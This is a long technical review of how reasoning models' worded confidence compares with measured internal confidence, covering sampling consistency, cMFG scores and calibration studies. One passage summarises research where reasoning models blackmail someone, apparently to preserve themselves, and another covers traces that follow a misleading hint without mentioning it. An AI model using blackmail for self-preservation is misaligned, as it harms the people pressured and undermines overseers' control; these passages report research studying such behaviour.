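In whole-answer sampling, researchers ignore the steps and compare only the final answers of complete traces. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested how well this agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. They used three open models, including DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. For each question they generated ten traces of up to 60,000 tokens, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from the ten to see what fewer samples would have shown. Confidence is the share of the K sampled answers that match the most common one:

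SC = (1/K) · Σ 1[aᵢ = â]

Here aᵢ is the answer from trace i, â is the most common answer, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The table shows the AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

| Subject | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Science, engineering and related subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

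With two samples, the score can only be 1 or 0.5, so it sorts questions into two groups. More samples allow finer distinctions, but they don't help much when a model repeats its mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B rose only from 0.570 with two samples to 0.597 with eight.

Long reasoning seems to make agreement between sampled answers less informative. Del and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort and found that, at equal token budgets, agreement separated right from wrong answers markedly less well at high effort. This is possibly because the model already tries and discards several candidate answers within a long trace, so some of the variation that would otherwise appear between samples occurs within one trace.

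Agreement between traces also misses information that a model's stated confidence contains. The researchers had the models state a confidence from 1 to 100 with each answer. In mathematics, averaging this number with the agreement between two traces gave an AUROC of 0.842, higher than either measure alone reached with eight traces. Repeated sampling is therefore one of several estimates of internal confidence, even when the whole trace is resampled and only the question is fixed.

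For the problem with methods A and B, whole-answer sampling gives the 0.5 that the step scores miss. But it can't show where in the trace the uncertainty arose, and its single number per question can't be compared with wording that changes from paragraph to paragraph.

### Following a step through to the outcome

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) keep everything before a chosen sentence fixed, have the model write the rest of the trace 100 times, and record how each version ends. This shows how much the sentence affects the outcome, not how sure the model is of the sentence.

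Their main test case is a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone, apparently to preserve itself. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. A judge model sorted the endings into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. For each sentence, the researchers compared the endings when the sentence was present with the endings when the model had written something different in its place:

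importance(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(outcome without Sᵢ) ‖ p(outcome with Sᵢ) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With only two possible outcomes, if the blackmail rate fell from 80 to 60 per cent without the sentence, the sentence's importance would be 0.105. A fall from 53 to 50 per cent would give 0.002.

Replacing a sentence once isn't always enough, because the model may write the same thing a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore replace the content each time it returns, and define the sentence's resilience as the number of replacements needed before it stops returning. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which nothing similar reappears. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four replacements and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences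 that set out a plan scored higher on this measure. The simpler measure, which let the content return, showed little difference between the types of sentence.

This makes a low score in the Yale study harder to interpret. If a model writes "check the units" in one trace but not within the next 200 tokens of another, the judge may count a disagreement. But the model may still check the units later and reach the same answer. Researchers would have to let the continuation run to the end to see whether it does.

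Another experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests that models often commit to an answer gradually. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and selected 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from each question, appended prefixes of the trace that grew by one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 completions from each prefix. The share of completions with the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the prefix grew, without a sudden jump at any one sentence.

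Hinted questions are a special case, but if commitment is usually this gradual, step scores can be high throughout a trace that the model would not repeat. Suppose the model has a 97 per cent chance of making the same choice again at each of 20 steps. The average confidence is 0.97, yet only 54 per cent of new traces would contain the same 20 choices. The final answer may stay the same despite many of these changes, but the step scores alone do not show how many.

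The three approaches give different results for the trace that happened to choose method A.

| Approach | What stays fixed | What the researchers compare | Result for the A/B example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-conditioned resampling | The question and earlier steps | The next 200 tokens with the original step | 0.5 at the choice, 1.0 at every later step |
| Whole-answer sampling | The question | Final answers | 0.5 |
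| Resampling to the outcome | The question and earlier sentences | Outcomes with and without a sentence | 12 in half the runs before the choice, in all of them after it |

The Yale study's method is preferable largely because it needs less computation. It uses at most 200 short continuations per trace, while the Thought Branches method would need 10,000 complete ones for a trace of 100 sentences.

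### From single traces to a whole dataset

The simplest summary of the traces' faithfulness scores is their mean, which Gani and colleagues call MFG. It favours models that are usually confident. Suppose a model always sounds completely sure, and its internal confidence is 0.95 on 90 traces and 0.25 on ten. Its MFG is 0.88, even though its wording greatly overstates its confidence on those ten traces.

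The cMFG score corrects for this by using ten equally weighted bins, each 0.1 wide. In the example, only two bins contain traces, and their average is 0.60. The formula doesn't specify how to count the eight empty ones. Empty bins are common with reasoning models because the average confidence over a long trace often stays within a narrow range. A perfectly faithful model whose confidence lies between 0.6 and 1.0 has traces in only four bins. It scores 0.40 if the empty bins count as 0, 0.70 if they count as 0.5, and 1.0 if they are left out.

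Gani and colleagues replace cMFG with a version they call cMFG\*, which they calculate as follows:

1. Sort the traces by average internal confidence.
2. Divide them into bins with equal numbers of traces.
3. Set the boundary between two bins halfway between the nearest traces on either side. The first and last bins end at the lowest and highest confidence in the data.
4. Average the faithfulness within each bin, then average the bins in proportion to their width on the confidence scale.

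In symbols, with wⱼ for the width of a bin and fⱼ for its average faithfulness,

cMFG\* = Σ wⱼ · fⱼ / Σ wⱼ

No bin is empty, and a perfectly faithful model scores 1.0 whatever range its confidence covers. A large cluster of traces at one confidence level can't dominate the result, because the bins that divide it up are narrow. Higher is better for all three scores, despite their names. Gani and colleagues expand MFG as "mean faithfulness gap", but Yona and colleagues use "mean faithful generation", which describes the quantity better.

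Weighting bins by width makes cMFG\* sensitive to outliers. Suppose 1,000 traces are split into ten bins of 100, with confidence spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 except for one trace at 0.1. The lowest bin stretches from 0.1 to about 0.63 and receives 66 per cent of the total weight, although 99 of its 100 traces have confidence of at least 0.6. Gani and colleagues do not state how many bins they used or whether they removed outliers.

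### What a model scores if its wording never changes

A good measure of faithful calibration should give a low score to a model that sounds equally sure whatever its internal confidence. Neither cMFG nor cMFG\* reliably does this. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from any of the studies. They assume that confidence is constant within each trace and the traces are spread evenly over the stated range.

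If internal confidence covers the whole scale from 0 to 1, a model with a constant decisiveness of d has a cMFG of

1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

The formula gives the earlier values of 0.5 for wording that is always decisive and 0.75, the maximum, for wording that is always half sure. Constant wording scores 0.5 only at the two ends of the decisiveness scale, although Yona and colleagues describe a cMFG of 0.5 as indicating wording that is independent of confidence.

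With cMFG\*, constant wording can score much higher, because only the range of confidence that the model uses counts. If a model's internal confidence runs from 0.6 to 0.9 and every trace has a decisiveness of 0.75, the gap is at most 0.15 and averages 0.075. The model then scores 0.925, even though its wording doesn't track its confidence. In general, constant wording in the middle of a range of width w scores 1 − w/4. The correction that stops cMFG\* from penalising a narrow range therefore also lets a model with a narrow range score well with wording that is always moderately confident.

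The table applies other patterns of wording to the same range, from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Wording | cMFG\* | Rank correlation with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.75 | 0.925 | Undefined, because the wording never varies |
| Random between 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.90 | About 0 |
| Always 0.1 below internal confidence | 0.90 | 1 |
| Reversed, so the surest traces sound least sure | 0.85 | −1 |
| Always 0.2 below internal confidence | 0.80 | 1 |

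The last model has the lowest score, even though a reader of its traces could tell exactly which ones it was surest of. The model with reversed wording would mislead the reader about every comparison but still scores 0.85. A cMFG\* of 0.8 or 0.9 can therefore occur whether the wording tracks confidence perfectly, ignores it, or moves in the wrong direction.

Spearman's rank correlation, the measure in the last column, separates these cases. It measures how similar the traces' ranking by decisiveness is to their ranking by internal confidence, so a constant offset does not affect it. Similarly, Del and colleagues chose AUROC over calibration error because a confidence score can rank answers correctly even if its numbers are on the wrong scale. Gani and colleagues report Spearman correlations for whole traces and for single steps alongside cMFG\*.

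The correlation can't replace the score, because a model that always sounded 0.5 less sure than it was would still have a correlation of 1. Noise in either measure also pulls the correlation towards zero, and a confidence score based on ten continuations is noisy. Hard problems may produce both more hedging and lower confidence, so a correlation across problems can reflect difficulty alone unless researchers compare traces of the same problem.

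A single extreme category can also produce most of a correlation. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by the internal confidence behind them and compared the rankings between datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation was 0.88 when they treated the absence of a hedge as a category and 0.27 when they left it out. The model's internal confidence consistently separated hedged from unhedged sentences, but the order of the hedges varied much more between datasets.

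Comparisons between cMFG\* scores need the same care, because DeepConf, RCC and sampling consistency can spread the same traces over ranges of different widths. Constant wording in the middle of the range would score 0.925 under a measure that spans 0.3 and 0.85 under one that spans 0.6, so a difference of several hundredths between two measures may come from the widths of their ranges rather than the wording.

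## What the Yale study found when it compared wording with the three signals

With an ordinary prompt, the wording of DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B matched their internal confidence moderately well under DeepConf and RCC, and less well under sampling consistency. Gani and colleagues, whose paper appears on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, obtained these cMFG\* scores, averaged over the five datasets:

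| Model | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.674 |

Sampling consistency gave the lowest score in all ten combinations of model and dataset. DeepConf gave the highest in eight, tied with RCC for DeepSeek-R1-8B on AIME, and came second to RCC for QwQ-32B on AIME. The individual scores ranged from 0.648 to 0.793.

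Part of the shortfall from 1.0 is probably measurement error. If the judge's errors on steps are as large as its errors on long texts, a model with perfectly faithful wording would score only about 0.84. The DeepConf averages are 0.06 to 0.08 below that. Estimating sampling consistency from ten continuations per step adds more noise, which would lower that model's score to about 0.81. The two models score 0.14 to 0.15 below that, so noise of this kind doesn't explain their low scores under sampling.

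The larger model was not clearly more faithful. QwQ-32B has four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1-8B, but it scored lower under RCC and DeepConf and only slightly higher under sampling. Gani and colleagues contrast this with a suggestion in MetaFaith that larger models express their confidence more faithfully. Comparing these two models is a weak test of that suggestion because they also differ in their training, and the differences of 0.01 to 0.04 in cMFG\* could also come from the models' different ranges of confidence.

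### Wording and accuracy on hard questions

The next table gives accuracy, average decisiveness and average internal confidence with the same prompt.

| Model and dataset | Correct | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LegalBench | 76.2% | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.674 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, MuSR | 63.9% | 0.666 | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 62.8% | 0.834 | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
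| DeepSeek-R1-8B, SuperGPQA | 40.4% | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.843 | 0.663 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 6.3% | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.753 | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| QwQ-32B, LegalBench | 82.3% | 0.624 | 0.766 | 0.737 | 0.809 |
| QwQ-32B, MuSR | 65.3% | 0.541 | 0.736 | 0.665 | 0.806 |
| QwQ-32B, SuperGPQA | 46.7% | 0.676 | 0.859 | 0.668 | 0.699 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11.2% | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |

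DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 6.3 per cent of HLE questions correctly, yet its traces had an average decisiveness of 0.680, slightly higher than on LegalBench, where it answered 76.2 per cent correctly. QwQ-32B's traces were less decisive overall, but their wording was no better a guide to accuracy across these datasets. Their decisiveness was almost the same on MuSR (0.541) and HLE (0.545), although the model answered 65.3 per cent of MuSR questions and 11.2 per cent of HLE questions correctly.

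These figures are only a rough measure of overconfidence. Decisiveness is averaged over all the steps of a trace, and one wrong assumption among fifty sound calculations can ruin the answer. LegalBench also includes yes-or-no questions, which a model can often get right by guessing. Even so, a reader who judged from the general tone of DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces which of these two datasets it handled better would choose the wrong one.

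Wording that perfectly matched the model's internal confidence would not have helped a reader much, because that confidence was also high on HLE. Under RCC and DeepConf, DeepSeek-R1-8B was more confident on HLE than on LegalBench. Its sampling confidence was lower on HLE, but only 0.653 compared with 0.746 on LegalBench.

Faithfulness varied much less than accuracy. Across the five datasets, DeepSeek-R1-8B's cMFG\* under DeepConf stayed between 0.766 and 0.793. Gani and colleagues take this as further evidence that faithful and factual calibration are separate properties. That is plausible, but the scores could also be stable because cMFG\* only slightly penalises wording that doesn't vary with internal confidence.

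The researchers also looked at wrong answers separately, counting one as very confident if its confidence was in the top quarter of all wrong answers under the same measure. A large share of the wrong answers on AIME fell into this group under DeepConf, as did a large share of those on LegalBench under sampling consistency. This fits the averages in the table, where DeepConf is highest on AIME for both models and sampling consistency is highest on LegalBench. A developer looking for a model's most confident mistakes would therefore get a different list from each measure.

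### Why DeepConf agrees best with the wording

Gani and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between decisiveness and each confidence score separately for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, then averaged the results. The last column below converts each average into the chance that the more decisively worded of two random traces also has the higher confidence score, assuming both scores follow bell curves. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

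| Comparison | Rank correlation with decisiveness | Chance that the surer-sounding one has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf, whole traces | 0.631 | 72% |
| DeepConf, single steps | 0.445 | 65% |
| RCC, single steps | 0.210 | 57% |
| Sampling consistency, single steps | 0.163 | 55% |
| Sampling consistency, whole traces | 0.104 | 53% |

The researchers computed the correlations within each dataset, so differences between datasets, such as assertive wording in AIME algebra and cautious wording in MuSR prose, can't have produced the 0.631 correlation. Differences in difficulty between problems in the same dataset still could have. The correlation for DeepConf is also higher for traces than for steps, which would make sense if averaging over many steps cancels much of the judge's error.

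Gani and colleagues attribute DeepConf's lead to its dependence on the surface form of the text. The judge and DeepConf score the same words, the judge by how sure they sound and DeepConf by how few alternatives the model had at each position. In a routine calculation such as "4 + 8 = 12", the next token is nearly certain and the text sounds sure. Where the model wrote a question such as "What if n is even?", it could have written many other things, and the judge probably gives the question a low rating. Words such as "wait" add to the overlap, since Fu and colleagues saw confidence drop around them. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between calculating and exploring, whether or not the model is uncertain about the result.

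The surface text can't be the whole explanation, however, because RCC also uses token probabilities from the same text and its step correlation is only 0.210. RCC's smoothing, which carries over 60 per cent of the previous score, accounts for some of the difference. If local confidence varied independently from step to step, the correlation between a step's local confidence and its RCC score would be

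√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

Smoothing would then reduce a correlation of 0.445 to about 0.36, and the reduction would be smaller if neighbouring steps tend to have similar confidence. The rest of the drop to 0.210 must come from other differences between the two measures. For example, RCC selects tokens through hidden states, and it uses the probability of the written token instead of the shape of the whole distribution.

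Sampling consistency is the only measure that compares the trace with newly generated text. Its weak correlation with wording could mean that wording is a poor predictor of what the model would write again, or that ten continuations at up to 20 steps give too noisy an estimate. If the true sampling confidence of traces had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the estimate for each trace had a typical error of 0.07, noise would reduce a correlation of 0.631 to about 0.52. Noise alone could reduce it to 0.104 only if the traces differed very little in their true confidence.

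A reader can therefore infer something from the wording about how predictable the text was to the model as it wrote, but much less about whether the model would take the same steps again.

### Whether the traces overstate or understate confidence

Gani and colleagues found that, under two of the three measures, the traces more often understated than overstated the model's internal confidence, though a common complaint about language models is that they sound surer than they should.

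| Measure | Confidence above wording | Wording above confidence | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 65.4% | 26.9% | 7.7% |
| DeepConf | 54.1% | 31.2% | 14.7% |
| Sampling consistency | 46.4% | 44.7% | 8.9% |

The complaint and the finding are compatible because the complaint is about wording relative to accuracy, while the finding is about wording relative to internal confidence. On HLE, both models' wording was far too confident for their accuracy. But in most cases in the table, internal confidence measured by RCC and DeepConf was even higher than the wording conveyed. DeepSeek-R1-8B's decisiveness on HLE, for example, was 0.680, which is far above its accuracy of 0.063 but below its DeepConf average of 0.726.

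On HLE, QwQ-32B would have scored higher for faithfulness under RCC if it had sounded completely sure at every step, but its text would have been more misleading, because it answered 89 per cent of the questions wrongly. With a decisiveness of 1 at every step, its mean faithfulness would have equalled its average RCC confidence, 0.820. With its actual wording, the mean can't have exceeded 0.725, because the average gap between confidence and decisiveness at each step is at least as large as the gap between their averages, 0.275.

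The percentages also make the direction of the mismatch look more certain than it is, because it depends on how each measure is scaled. Dividing the DeepConf scores by 10 instead of 8 would have lowered the average over the five datasets from 0.766 to about 0.61 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and from 0.694 to about 0.56 for QwQ-32B. Both averages would have been below the models' average decisiveness scores of 0.717 and 0.628, and the majority for DeepConf would probably have reversed. RCC has no such divisor, but it averages the probabilities of written tokens, many of which are almost forced, such as the second half of a long word. An RCC score of 0.82 therefore need not mean that the model gives its claims an 82 per cent chance of being true.

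The judge may bias the result in the same direction. Some of its rated examples would lead it to give low scores to questions and to phrases such as "highly unlikely". If it does so, the traces appear more hesitant than they are, and all three measures more often show higher confidence than the wording expresses.

Sampling consistency has the most natural scale because it is a simple share of continuations. Its near-even split probably combines opposite tendencies in the two models. Averaged over the five datasets with the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-R1-8B's decisiveness was above its sampling confidence (0.717 against 0.682), while QwQ-32B's was well below (0.628 against 0.760). Most of the understatement under RCC also comes from QwQ-32B, whose average RCC confidence was 0.813. DeepSeek-R1-8B's was 0.730, almost the same as its decisiveness.

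Average decisiveness and average confidence can be close even when the two differ at individual steps. On HLE, DeepSeek-R1-8B's average decisiveness and DeepConf confidence differ by 0.046, but its mean faithfulness is 0.786, so the average gap at a single step is 0.214. The model is too assertive at some steps and too tentative at others, so making its wording uniformly more or less assertive would not fix most of the mismatch.

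### From the start of a trace to its end

Gani and colleagues compared faithfulness at the beginnings and ends of traces, averaging over datasets and prompts. It rose consistently towards the end in QwQ-32B, as one might expect when a model stops exploring and settles on an answer. In DeepSeek-R1-8B, it fell slightly as the model's wording diverged from its internal confidence.

The token limit may contribute to the difference. Many of DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces run close to the limit and may stop in the middle of a calculation. QwQ-32B's traces vary more in length, so their last steps are more likely to be actual conclusions. Conclusions tend to be worded confidently, and the model's confidence in them given the preceding steps is usually high too, so the two scores are close.

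The researchers plotted trace length against faithfulness for each dataset to check whether length could explain the pattern, and found no simple relationship. The choice of confidence measure mattered more, with sampling consistency giving lower and more scattered faithfulness at most lengths. Comparing finished traces with unfinished ones would be a more direct test, but these plots don't separate the two.

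Confidence also changed most abruptly when measured by sampling consistency, which had the largest drops within a trace. This is to be expected, because a sampling score can fall from 1.0 to 0.3 between neighbouring steps if seven of ten continuations diverge, whereas smoothing limits how far the RCC score can drop in one step. A sudden loss of confidence under one measure may therefore barely appear under another.

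### Three traces in detail

QwQ-32B's LegalBench trace about powers of attorney has a faithfulness of 0.747 under RCC, 0.870 under DeepConf and 0.615 under sampling consistency. The prompt asked the model to express its degree of confidence.

A comparison of average confidence with average decisiveness would give better scores, such as 0.839 under RCC, because mismatches in opposite directions would cancel. The published figures show how much of each kind the trace contains. Let U be the average amount by which confidence exceeds wording, counting steps where it doesn't as zero, and let O be the same for wording above confidence. Then

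gap between averages = |U − O|
average step gap = U + O

With the published values, these equations give U and O for each measure.

| Measure | Gap between averages | Average step gap | U | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.161 | 0.253 | 0.207 | 0.046 |
| DeepConf | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.010 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.315 | 0.385 | 0.350 | 0.035 |

Under DeepConf, O is close to zero, so the wording was below the model's confidence at nearly every step where the two differed noticeably. Under RCC, the wording was above the model's confidence more often than under DeepConf, possibly because RCC's smoothing keeps confidence low for a few steps after a doubtful one. The sampling row is approximate if the trace has more than 20 steps, because the researchers would then have resampled only some of them.

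The trace's high sampling confidence, 0.880, seems at odds with its wording. At one point the model writes that it is "uncertain because the absence of prior case details makes it speculative". Gani and colleagues conclude that the model's path through the problem was stable even though its language was cautious. But if all ten continuations raise the same worry about missing case details, the judge will find them consistent with the original step, and the step's confidence will be 1.0. Its decisiveness will still be low, so the formula penalises the model for expressing a doubt it has every time.

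QwQ-32B's wrong three-step trace for the MuSR logbook question has a similar problem. Because its sampling confidence is 1.000, its faithfulness equals its decisiveness, and both are 0.667. The model would have scored perfectly on faithfulness if it had stated its wrong answer without hedging.

DeepSeek-R1-8B's much longer, correct trace has a decisiveness of 0.695 and a faithfulness of 0.703, only slightly higher than QwQ-32B's. The two traces sound about equally sure, but QwQ-32B's answer is wrong. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that trace length is a useful estimate of confidence, comparable to the confidence that models state in words. A shorter trace normally indicates more confidence, so QwQ-32B's three-step trace is misleading in the same way as its sampling score.

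The third trace concerns another MuSR story, in which a photographer's special lenses belong in a safe. DeepSeek-R1-8B was asked where a character called Mike would look for one of them, and after eleven steps it wrongly chose the storage area. Its sampling confidence was 0.927 but its decisiveness was only 0.427, which gives a faithfulness of 0.500, the lowest of the three MuSR traces. Yet the trace's hesitant wording would have given a reader good reason to check the answer.

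The researchers picked these examples to illustrate particular failures, so the examples don't indicate how common such cases are. They show that a model can get a low faithfulness score even when it gives a useful warning, and a higher one by repeating a mistake and sounding fairly sure of it.

### How far the results extend

Only these two open models have sampling results, so it is unclear whether the weak link between wording and sampling consistency holds for larger models.

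All three comparisons also use the same decisiveness scores from a single judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Errors in those scores would affect the overall level of faithfulness more than the ranking of the three measures, because the same errors enter every comparison. The small model that judges whether continuations agree affects only sampling consistency. If many of its verdicts are wrong, the correlation between sampling confidence and wording will be too low. Without published figures on its accuracy, it is hard to say how much of the difference between 0.104 and 0.631 comes from the reasoning models and how much from this judge.

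The most accurate confidence measure would not settle which verdict to believe, because current measures are all rather weak on reasoning traces. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that estimate confidence from a model's internal representations, and the best AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was only 0.672. A measure can also predict correctness well without being the one that the wording should match.

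Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single uncertainty signal, independent of how it is measured, that it could put into words. Their results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a single signal that all three measures capture badly. The study reports only the correlation of each confidence score with the wording. Correlations between the three scores on the same traces would help distinguish these explanations, especially with repeated sampling runs to show how much of the disagreement is noise.

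## Whether training a model to reason improves how it expresses confidence

The main Yale results describe two models that already reason, so they can't show whether reasoning training changed how faithful those models' wording is. Testing that requires comparing models that share a base model but differ in later training. Two teams have done this and reached opposite conclusions. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning models judge their own answers more accurately than ordinary models do. Gani and colleagues found that reasoning training makes a model's wording less faithful.

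### Stated confidence compared with accuracy

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. One pair is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Another is Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off and on. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain short factual questions, and the other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two multiple-choice collections, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

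The prompt asked the model to answer the question, assess its confidence by reviewing its reasoning, and then choose one of ten classes from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence into those models' traces to start the assessment. This method measures how confident the models say they are in their final answers when asked, rather than how sure their traces sound.

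The researchers scored these statements with expected calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated confidence, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "Almost certain" counts as 0.95, a wrong answer in that class adds 0.9025 to the sum and a right one adds 0.0025. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the calibration error.

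| Dataset | Model | Correct | Calibration error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.720 |
| NonambigQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 48.5% | 0.230 | 0.295 | 0.621 |
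| SuperGPQA, mathematics | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.2% | 0.115 | 0.218 | 0.677 |

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was strictly better in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. In the other three, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Their full tables show a fourth exception, in which R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has a slightly higher calibration error than its counterpart on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). The tables also give QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode identical figures, to three decimal places, on all six datasets. One set is probably a copying mistake, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. In a further test, where the models chose from the verbal labels alone, Qwen3-32B's figures differ from QwQ-32B's, and thinking mode cut its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079.

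Better accuracy can improve calibration without any change in the confidence a model expresses. If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On the SuperGPQA mathematics questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. That gain alone would lower the calibration error by 0.107, and the actual reduction was 0.115. The factual questions are a fairer test because long reasoning adds little to accuracy there. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model was slightly less accurate, but its calibration error was still 0.102 lower.

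If both models were overconfident at every confidence level on NonambigQA, the same arithmetic gives an average stated confidence of 0.814 for the ordinary model and 0.686 for the reasoning model. This suggests that reasoning training lowered the model's stated confidence, which had been too high, and brought it closer to the model's accuracy.

It is less clear that this model's confidence became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Across five draws of TriviaQA questions, its AUROC averaged 0.789, compared with 0.774 for its counterpart, with standard deviations of about 0.02. The lead disappeared when the researchers generated its traces at the recommended temperature instead of always taking the most likely token (0.767 against 0.769). Other pairs of models show larger gains. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from another family, had an AUROC of 0.777 on TriviaQA, compared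 with 0.675 for its ordinary counterpart.

### Alternatives and backtracking

Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to "slow thinking" behaviour, such as exploring alternatives, checking an answer and backtracking. They tested this in three ways.

In one test, researchers cut each trace at every tenth of its length, from 0 to 100 per cent, made the model answer at that point, and recorded its confidence. On the factual questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as more of the trace became available, with one exception for Qwen3-32B's calibration error. The non-reasoning models mostly showed no trend, and where there was one, calibration usually got worse. Their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with no reasoning.

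The researchers also edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model state its confidence again after reading the edited version. GPT-4.1 made two of the edits, one removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" and the other cutting everything that didn't support the final answer.

| What the model read | Calibration error, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
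|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of doubt or confidence | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives harmed calibration the most, although accuracy stayed almost the same. On TriviaQA, the model's calibration error was slightly higher with the pruned trace than with no trace. This is strong evidence that the model's stated confidence depends on what the trace contains, but weaker evidence about backtracking in particular, because the pruning also removed doubts. In a published example, the model considers Sweden and Norway before settling on Denmark, and the original trace ends "fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure". The pruned version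 omits the other countries and the doubt, leaving only arguments for Denmark, which gives the model good reason to become more confident in that answer.

Removing only the expressions of doubt and confidence made the model overconfident but raised its AUROC on both datasets. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model then using almost only two confidence levels on TriviaQA, 95 and 65 per cent. However, merging two levels raises AUROC only if the model had ranked the answers within them worse than chance. A simpler reading is that the hedges lowered the model's stated confidence to a more realistic average but made it slightly harder for the model to separate right answers from wrong ones.

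In the third test, the researchers showed the ordinary models three of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces as examples to imitate. On TriviaQA this cut GLM-4's calibration error from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796. These figures somewhat overstate the gain, because the starting values come from a two-turn prompt that worked badly for GLM-4. With the ordinary prompt its calibration error was 0.084. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on NonambigQA, the examples raised AUROC from 0.658 to 0.696, which is still below the 0.720 it reached with the ordinary prompt. In their published abstract, Yoon and colleagues present this test as fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the gains. That claim is too strong, because the examples also demonstrate a longer, more hesitant style of writing, and either the length or the hesitancy could have lowered the models' stated confidence.

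*Thinking Out Loud*, by Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, also reports that both fine-tuning on reasoning traces and reinforcement learning can improve the calibration of stated confidence. There is therefore fairly good evidence that training a model to reason can improve its calibration, but weaker evidence about why.

### More reasoning from the same model

A comparison of two models can't separate the effect of training from the effect of writing more. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, kept the model fixed and varied the length of its reasoning. They also used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with 270 questions from five datasets. They cut the trace off at a set number of tokens, and if the model tried to stop earlier, they added "Wait," to make it continue. The model then gave an answer and a confidence percentage.

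Without reasoning, the confidence percentage barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. After 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC reached 0.80, and the highest value at any length was 0.88. Average confidence in correct answers stayed at about 95 per cent, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80 per cent. Accuracy also rose, from 41 to 63 per cent. On factual questions, however, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy rose only from 51 to 53 per cent.

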